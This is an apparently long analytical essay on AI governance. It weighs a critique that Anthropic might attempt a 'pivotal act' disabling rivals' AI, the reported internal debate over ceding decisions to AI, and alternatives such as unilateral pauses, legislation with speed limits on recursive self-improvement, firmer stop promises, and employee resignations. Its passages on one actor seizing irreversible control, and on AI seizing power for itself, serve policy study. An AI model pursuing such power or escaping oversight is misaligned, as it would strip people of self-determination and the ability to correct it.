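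People around Anthropic talk a little like this. Vendrov, the former employee, compares the company's outlook with that of the Los Alamos physicists after the first nuclear test, who realised that humanity had to learn to live together or die. He says the serious people who then built the international institutions failed to find successors, and the halls of power are now full of "scared teenagers in tailored suits". Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is deeply unclear whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

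But the people at Anthropic are modern-day humans too. Vendrov writes that a "fear-greed complex" paralysed him when he worked there three years ago. Anyone who argues that this company should decide because people are flawed has to show that Anthropic would use the power better than whoever would otherwise have it, and would keep doing so for years when nobody could take it away. It isn't enough for Anthropic to be kinder or more thoughtful than the average politician.

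Being able to correct a mistake can matter more than being good. Imagine that Anthropic, acting alone and irreversibly, would make the right choice 70% of the time, while governments would make it only 60% of the time. Governments notice half of their bad choices, though, and then try again with the same odds. Their overall chance of ending up with the right choice is

60% + (40% × 50% × 60%) = 72%

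The less moral decision-maker does slightly better, because it gets a second try. These numbers are invented, and a bigger moral advantage would reverse the result. Still, anyone who seriously doubts the morality of everyone now alive has a good reason to keep large decisions reversible, and a pivotal act is among the least reversible decisions.

In a more attractive version of CA23's defence, Anthropic could gather power only to stop anyone worse from doing something permanent, and leave the big questions open until humanity had had time to think. This would at least fit the purpose of a pivotal act. But Anthropic would have to hand the power back at some point, and people who took it because others weren't moral enough would find it easy to decide that others still weren't ready.

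CA23's wording also describes what might motivate Anthropic. A motive can explain why a company seeks power without showing that it should, and Anthropic has a much more ordinary motive: it wants to sell its products. The defence might be more convincing if a morally better AI, rather than the company's staff, were the eventual decision-maker. By coincidence, a public argument about a similar idea began four days before CA23's post.

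### The dispute over ceding decisions to AI

In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. The reasoning is that refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars are statistically safer than human drivers.

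Mills also described a product slide from several years ago that came out in litigation. It summed up the future Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Rivals quickly disagreed with the idea, mostly without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball told Axios that the handover view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects a handover welcomes it.

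Amodei answered the same day (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He said he opposed handing governance to AI, but distinguished this from letting it do particular tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop stronger AI on its own. He accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

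Both sides had commercial reasons to argue. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price that day, and its competitors would like customers and politicians to think it wants machines in charge. The reported consensus covers only "some employees". A slide from years ago is also weak evidence about a plan for next year, even though it contains an alarming phrase.

Amodei's earlier remarks are better evidence, and most of them fit the line he drew. Mills quotes him as telling *The New York Times* in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to the humans working on them. Both remarks are about handing over tasks, and he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

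Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes, as only one possibility, a future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps guided by human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, so the passage suggests that the line between tasks and governance is less clear than his rebuttal implied.

None of this amounts to planning a pivotal act. People could hand decisions to AI gradually, by voting for it, spread them across several companies' systems, and take them back if they went badly. A pivotal act is sudden, and nobody else gets a vote. Someone could support either one and strongly oppose the other. The difference would disappear if people trusted only one company's AI with authority, because that company would then control a vastly powerful AI.

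An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This is more reassuring about the risk of an AI seizing power for itself than about the risk of a company seizing power, because an AI that never resists its overseers would be very useful to such a company.

### What the charge rests on

Amodei's clearest statement against anything like a pivotal act came in his reply to Axios. "We should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination", he said, for the sake of efficiency or security. A company that disabled everyone else's AI would be sacrificing both for security. He might say the same if he were secretly planning to do this, so the statement doesn't prove that he isn't. But it makes such a plan harder to carry out, because anyone at Anthropic asked to help could quote it back to him.

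CA23's side can cite Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mills adds that he told CBS in February that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. But that remark was about responding to adversaries who had already deployed such weapons, whereas in a pivotal act one actor moves first, against everybody.

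In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because in practice it leads to a backlash. He also sees a decent chance that "much more significant action" will eventually be warranted, given stronger evidence of imminent danger. He is writing about government regulation, and wants even that to impose the least burden necessary, though a suspicious reader could take the passage as a hint of the final gamble.

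Critch wrote in 2022 that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind did not seem to support the pivotal act philosophy, and that he was relieved that none of the successful research groups he had talked to found the argument convincing. Yudkowsky doubted that the owners of the big AI companies, or their governments, would knowingly go along with a pivotal act. Both judgements are old, and Anthropic has become far more powerful since. But the newer evidence from Axios describes a belief that people should hand over authority, and doesn't show anyone at Anthropic planning to take it.

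The pivotal act is therefore the part of CA23's account that depends most on inference. Amodei proposes to deal with rivals through laws, export controls and an agreement with China. That may not work, and CA23 could reasonably say that Anthropic would then have no other way to finish what it started.

The more realistic danger is probably a company that never planned a pivotal act but reaches the last week of its lead believing that its AI is safe and its nearest rival is reckless, with no treaty in force. Yudkowsky's argument for acting alone would look much more persuasive then than it does now, and the company would have very little time to find the flaw in it.

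## What should Anthropic and its employees do instead?

CA23 ends with suggestions for improving Anthropic's "expected impact on the world", some for the company and some for individual employees. That aim rules out very little, since a company that does more harm than good can improve its impact by closing. Addressing employees separately makes sense because an employee who thinks Anthropic is making a mistake has to decide whether to stay, even if the company never changes its plans.

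The post has drawn few direct replies, with only six comments after a day. The larger argument about what a company like Anthropic should do has centered on Alexander's *Against SURA*. The people in that argument weren't answering CA23, and most of them wrote before the post appeared. Together with Amodei, they cover four main courses of action.

| Course | What Anthropic would do | What it assumes about rivals | How it could fail |
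|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | Stop capability work now, for a fixed time or until it is clear whether others will follow | OpenAI and Google will feel pressure to stop too | Nobody follows, and Anthropic loses its lead |
| Pause and negotiate | Support an immediate American halt and a deal with China | China will see the halt as a sign that the United States is serious | Talks drag on while China catches up |
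| Legislation | Lobby for rules that bind every leading company | American rivals will obey, and export controls will hold China back | Congress acts too late or passes something weak |
| Race with a firmer promise | Keep going, but fix in advance when it will stop | They will stay far enough behind for the stop to be useful | Anthropic rewrites the promise or has no lead left |

Anthropic could combine these. It is already asking for legislation while it delays a training run.

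### A pause that starts now

In mid-2026, after Anthropic published its paper on recursive self-improvement, LessWrong users discussed a proposal for the company to pause alone for three months. Anthropic would put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify the pause, and announce that there was now a serious risk of somebody building an AI nobody could control. It would also ask the other companies to stop and to share the safety work.

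The proposal depends on how others would react. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both said in the past that they would stop if the others did, and a real pause would pressure them to follow through. Governments might respond too. After Anthropic held back its Mythos model, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies would probably carry on, but the proposal assumes they couldn't catch up much in three months.

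Commenters objected that Anthropic could pause like this only once. If nobody followed and it started again with little to show for the three months, people would take its next warning less seriously. One commenter thought a pause would work better later, when more researchers at more companies were worried. Another thought the Mythos decision had impressed people because the danger was specific and easy to understand, and doubted that a pause over a vaguer danger would impress them. A company that stayed ahead could also keep gaining customers, staff and credibility with governments, and might use them to help bring about a global pause.

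The argument for waiting is reasonable, but it works only if the later pause happens, so anyone who prefers to wait should be able to say what Anthropic is waiting for. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a pause now has a 5% chance of setting off a global one, and that a later pause would have a 15% chance. If there is only a 50% chance that Anthropic would pause later, and a 50% chance that others would still have time to respond, then waiting has less than a 4% chance of leading to a global pause, and Anthropic should pause now.

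Someone defending the proposal argued that Anthropic had little to lose by giving up the lead. If a smart enough AI can solve alignment, whichever company leads next will use its AI to solve it, since no company wants to lose control of its own systems. If alignment is really hard, it makes no difference who fails at it. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where only a careful company would succeed. Anthropic's founders had those cases in mind, and nobody knows how common they are.

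The length of the pause is a bigger problem. If Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is less than a month, a three-month pause that OpenAI ignored would leave Anthropic at least two months behind. The proposal is fairly convincing about the slower companies, but the nearest rivals would have to join the pause.

Irving offers a less demanding version, in which the company resumes training if others don't follow. The pause could cover only its frontier training runs or also smaller-scale capability research. The company would first define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, then tighten the definition later with other companies and countries. This would save a lot of time, because if three companies had to agree first on what counts as capability research, the negotiations could last longer than any company's lead.

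Anthropic's delayed pretraining run looks a little like the mildest form of Irving's pause, but Anthropic tied the restart to its own safety progress, not to its rivals' actions. OpenAI therefore can't extend the delay by joining it. Anthropic could give its rivals a reason to stop by announcing that it would wait another month for every leading company that also held back a run. It could review the offer after two weeks, when it would probably still have some of its lead.

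### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander opposes SURA, the view that the only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Mowshowitz quotes the three things that Alexander thinks it requires. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their employees must quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their employer is better than its competitors. A country that takes alignment seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever it expects other countries to do.

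Alexander complains that people who make these demands are wrecking his fallback plan, a late joint pause, for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause. Until about 2023, he writes, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for the fallback. He thinks they were right to put more effort into a global pause after ChatGPT got the public's attention, but that they have now gone too far. He says newcomers either don't know that anyone ever took the fallback seriously or suspect that it is an accelerationist trick.

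Lifland's scores from *AI 2040* allow a rough estimate of what is at stake. He gives a 42% chance of a great future after a verified international slowdown, 20% if the leading company burns some of its lead, and 10% if everyone races at nearly full speed. Let f be the chance that Anthropic would really burn its lead if it stayed in the race, and x the chance that stopping now would bring about the international slowdown. If either hope fails, the result is the ordinary race. The chances of a great future are then:

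staying: 10% + 10% × f

stopping: 10% + 32% × x

Stopping is better if x is more than about 0.31 × f.

| Chance that Anthropic would burn its lead | Chance of an international slowdown that would justify stopping |
|---|---|
| 100% | 31% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 3% |

If Anthropic were certain to spend its lead, Alexander would be right by a wide margin, because hardly anyone thinks one company's pause has a 31% chance of producing a treaty. If Anthropic almost certainly wouldn't spend its lead, it would lose much less by stopping. People who argue about unilateral pauses may therefore disagree mainly about how much they trust Anthropic.

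The calculation favors stopping by assuming that a race without Anthropic would be no worse than a race with it. If the chance of a great future fell to 8% without Anthropic, the last figure in the table would be about 9% instead of 3%. But the calculation also favors staying, by ignoring the possibility that Anthropic makes everyone else go faster.

Mowshowitz accepts more of Alexander's argument than the title of the reply suggests. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that so many of the good futures come through the fallback, but denies that the two plans compete as much as Alexander thinks. Persuading companies to take alignment seriously, educating politicians and building verification technology would help both plans, though not equally. Extreme calls to stop might damage the fallback, but Mowshowitz tentatively expects reasonable ones to help it. For example, a chief executive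 who wanted to pause at the last moment could more easily defend the decision if the public had been demanding a pause for a year.

Mowshowitz also argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" not to stop. Alexander has a reason, but it applies to a company that will use its lead well, and such a company would have to show that it will.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander for a more economic reason. AI companies can lower the risk by taking expensive precautions, such as monitoring a model more closely during training or delaying it when the situation looks risky. They can afford this only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everybody would take more risks.

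This is a good argument for having a lead, and it applies to the small delays Amodei describes as well as to one long pause at the end. But Decker also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. If so, a pause now would prevent little immediate danger, but Anthropic would also have plenty of time to win back any lead it lost this winter. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored Decker's post, though Decker says its views are independent.

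Vitalik starts from the moral rule that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Racing does badly by this rule because every company can believe it is the careful one. Irving's conditional pause does well because all companies would stop if they all adopted it. An unconditional pause also passes, but anyone who pauses can end up much worse off if others don't.

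Vitalik thinks the mistake comes from a shift in the Bay Area AI scene from "large-coalition" thinking, where plans need terms that people elsewhere could accept, to "small-coalition" thinking, where plans rely on a few like-minded companies winning. He has some sympathy for open-weight developers in China and other countries, and understands why people would object to a small group in one country deciding who gets the best AI. Anthropic would meet the same objection if it wanted other countries to trust it with a decisive lead.

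### Ukraine, nuclear weapons and the second militia

Alexander replied to Vitalik with analogies, which Pace quotes. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but doesn't think one should disarm while its enemies stay armed. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils. He hates Twitter but stays on it because bad people would dominate it if the good ones left.

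Pace prefers other analogies. In one, the Mexican government discovers that drug cartels are raising an army to overthrow it. A second group of citizens is also raising an army, to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels, and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it manages to stop the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest its members too. In another analogy, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill all crops and then everyone on Earth, and one country builds an arsenal so that it can threaten to do so before a worse country does.

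Pace's analogies are closer to the AI race for anyone who thinks that even Anthropic would run a large risk, because humanity might die out even if a careful company builds a superintelligence first. Nobody expects a Ukrainian victory to cause human extinction. Alexander's nuclear example is also weaker than it looks, because a company that pauses mainly loses customers and influence, while a country that disarms may invite an attack. Missiles can also deter an attack without leaving their silos, but Anthropic's lead doesn't stop OpenAI from training its next model.

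Pace's stories put the reader in charge of a government that can beat both militias, but in reality nobody has yet shown that they can stop all the AI companies. An employee or a single company is closer to Alexander's Ukrainian soldier, who has to choose without knowing whether anybody will end the war. So Pace's may be good advice for governments, which should stop both racers if they can, while Alexander's is defensible advice for people who have no government to turn to.

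### Pausing to bargain with China

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to be that government, by pausing at once and then negotiating with China. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down. Lifland says the group's main goal is to keep anyone from building an AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to do it safely.

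This begins much like the national version of SURA, but it doesn't fit Alexander's definition because it includes a plan for what to do if the race continues. It also differs from a pause by Anthropic alone. If the government halted every American company, the relevant lead would be America's lead over China rather than Anthropic's short lead over OpenAI.

That lead limits how long the talks can last. On Amodei's figures, it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so six months of failed talks could use up most or all of it. Developing AI "as slowly as possible without losing" would then mean going at almost full speed. The lead might shrink more slowly than that, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have no new ones to copy. Suppose America starts nine months ahead and a third of China's progress comes from copying. If the copying stopped as soon as the pause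 began, three months of talks would shorten the lead by two months, to seven.

American negotiators could set a deadline to protect the rest of the lead. But a Chinese government that meant to race anyway could keep talking until the deadline passed. So the negotiators would need to ask early for something that a government stalling for time wouldn't want to give, such as inspectors' access to a few data centres, and offer the same in return.

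Anthropic can't order any of this, but it could ask for it. So far, Amodei has called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. The first argument is a serious objection to a halt that outlasts America's lead, but not to a pause that ends before China catches up. Such a pause would delay the benefits by several months. And if people can build AI safely but don't yet know how, it would give them time to learn.

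### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's alternative is to slow the industry by law. His second essay proposes that American legislation on the most advanced AI should include at least:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory testing by government agencies, or by outside organisations that they license
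- embedded evaluators with roughly employee-like access at every frontier company
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve future ones
- measures to pace the frontier of AI as a whole

An agency could make the waiting period much longer. The government could also block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The power over internal use matters most for a plan like the one CA23 describes, because without it a company could race in private while selling nothing new.

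Amodei wants this to be a minimum. He writes, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, that states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies that obey the new law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This position is a clear improvement on the draft Anthropic showed to congressional offices earlier in the autumn, which would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points, and would let federal law override the states only on narrow matters covered by the legislation itself and on ordinary questions such as deepfakes, content labels or child safety.

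Both also think liability isn't enough by itself. A company that might have to pay for a data breach has a good reason to prevent one. But if it destroyed half the world's economy, it could never pay the damages, so the threat of a lawsuit would be far too weak compared with the harm.

American law can't bind Chinese companies, so Amodei also supports three bills on advanced chips. His plan depends on export controls to keep China far enough behind for American companies to slow down. He could well be right that the lead is large enough for some reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. A lead of 6 to 12 months leaves room for several waits of 60 to 90 days, but not for the many years the AI Futures Project thinks necessary.

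Lifland supports the assessments, the outside testing and the embedded evaluators. He also wants the government to be able to block models. He expects disputes over its decisions, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them, but he thinks giving the government that power would still be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest.

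Lifland and Amodei disagree more about how to control the pace of frontier AI development. Amodei has more hope for blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research and development. Regulators could enforce such a limit without first agreeing on how dangerous a particular model is, which is hard to measure.

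A limit's effect would depend on what it covered. Cotra uses a simple model of research in which researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally, so a company finds better methods at a rate proportional to the square root of their product. In this model, a limit that halved the computing power for experiments would slow progress by about 29%. If AI did nearly all the research and the limit also halved the number of AI researchers the company could run, progress would slow by half. A company would have a strong incentive to relabel research as other work, such as customer service, so inspectors would need to see what its chips were doing.

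The legislation's main weakness is its timing. The AI Futures Project expects that in 2027 an AI will be able to replace the best human researchers. Amodei has published what he calls an early outline. Congress would still have to write and pass a bill, and the agency would then need staff. If that took until 2028, the speed limit might begin after the period it was meant to slow.

But a law would solve a problem that no internal policy at Anthropic can. The company says it can't stop alone, and its rivals could say the same. Under a law, none of them would have to stop first, and Anthropic's executives wouldn't have to judge their own model while a competitor was catching up.

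### Staying in the race with a firmer promise

Alexander's fallback works only if the careful companies actually spend their lead. Anthropic could make this more likely by replacing Amodei's statement that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" with a promise outsiders could check.

A promise of this kind would need to specify a test, a judge, a minimum length for the pause and a condition for resuming. For example, Anthropic could promise that if METR's embedded staff found that its models could replace its research team, it would halt capability work within two days and keep it halted for at least three weeks. It would then resume only if METR agreed that the safeguards were adequate or a rival had caught up. The exact numbers matter less than choosing them now, before anyone knows how inconvenient they will be.

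Letting METR decide would also protect the decision from the small biases that can build up as a risk report passes through a company. But METR would become extremely powerful, and both sides would pressure it. If one finding could cost Anthropic's shareholders a hundred billion dollars, METR would need a lot of protection, and perhaps a second evaluator to share the blame.

Anthropic could still change the policy, as it did in February. It could make changes harder by requiring six months' notice, or by pledging stock that it would forfeit if it broke the promise. But a very firm promise might force Anthropic to stop for the wrong danger and leave it without a lead when the real one came.

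This course would fix only part of what is wrong with the plan CA23 describes. It would make the pause more likely but wouldn't lengthen it. If Anthropic's lead is three weeks, it would get three weeks of research, however sincerely it had promised to stop.

### Should employees leave?

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 and his accompanying warning about human extinction attracted a lot of attention. According to Trent, Coxon left days before Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Anderson Cooper interviewed Amodei that month and, according to So8res, asked him, "Do you earnestly believe that AI could kill all humans?" Coxon had used the words "earnestly believe" in his warning.

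Mowshowitz writes in a section heading that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". It clearly got attention, but it is less clear that Coxon changed what any company did. Amodei called for a slower pace within days, but his essay was 3,800 words long, so he had probably already started it, and the summer's break-ins had given him other reasons to write it.

People can also raise the alarm without leaving. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while leading alignment work at Anthropic. Coxon's resignation is added evidence of sincerity because it meant giving up a job, whereas Hubinger could be wrong about the risk and lose nothing. But journalists may care just as much that Hubinger agrees and still leads the work.

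One person leaving Anthropic usually has a small direct effect. If the company can hire a replacement who does the job 90% as well, it loses a tenth of that person's work. This applies both to people who make models stronger and to people who make them safer. The effect is larger if the person is very hard to replace or if many people leave together.

A researcher who trains more capable models speeds up Anthropic and, through competition, everyone else. Under Alexander's plan, this work is useful because it widens the lead that Anthropic will later spend on a pause. Anyone who doubts that Anthropic will pause has little reason to keep doing it. Alignment researchers who share that doubt have less reason to leave, because better safety methods help in a race as well as in a pause, and other companies can copy them.

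Pace ends with an employee whose company worked on AI safety while a competitor was building a doomsday device. The company now decides to build one too, since its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety, and the employee must choose between staying and condemning both companies. Most readers will want the employee to quit, though that is less clearly right for someone whose job is to work out how to disarm the device, especially if both companies will finish theirs anyway. But that person's presence can also reassure colleagues who are building it and help the company recruit.

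Joe Carlsmith chose to join Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would help design Claude's character and constitution, after almost seven years at a large philanthropic funder where he had studied the risks of advanced AI. He has since argued publicly for collective restraint, so joining the company hasn't kept him quiet. He shared the 2025 post with Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and made clear that he spoke only for himself. Sharing a draft with them is ordinary courtesy for a new employee, but it might discourage someone who wanted to write a much harsher post.

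If everyone who is worried leaves, less worried people will draft the risk reports, read them and decide whether to object. This may be the best reason for a concerned employee to stay, provided that they do object. Someone who keeps quiet for years to protect their chance to take part in one crucial decision may get so used to keeping quiet that they don't object then either.

Many employees can press for change from inside together. On 28 July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Less than seven weeks later, Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title. The letter may have persuaded him, or shown him that his staff would welcome what he already wanted to say. The signers asked for tools and government support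 instead of an immediate halt, which probably helped the letter get so many signatures, and they demanded very little from their own employers.

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that anyone could safely release the companies' most capable internal models, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and others whether to train new ones at all. Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models and its delay to the next pretraining run became public.

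Employees may have brought about those decisions, or Axios may have heard about discussions that executives had already started. Either way, the two measures affect a race very differently. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use it to build the next one. Employees who want to slow the race should press the company about training and internal research, even though releases get more attention.

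Employees could also borrow Irving's idea and make a conditional promise. A few hundred researchers might announce that they will stop work if Anthropic begins a certain kind of training without an outside review. Nobody would have to give up a job yet, and the company would know the consequences in advance. Such a threat can be powerful. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the staff said they might leave, and he was back within days. But most of them had a financial interest in restoring their chief executive, whereas Anthropic's staff would be threatening the value of their own shares.
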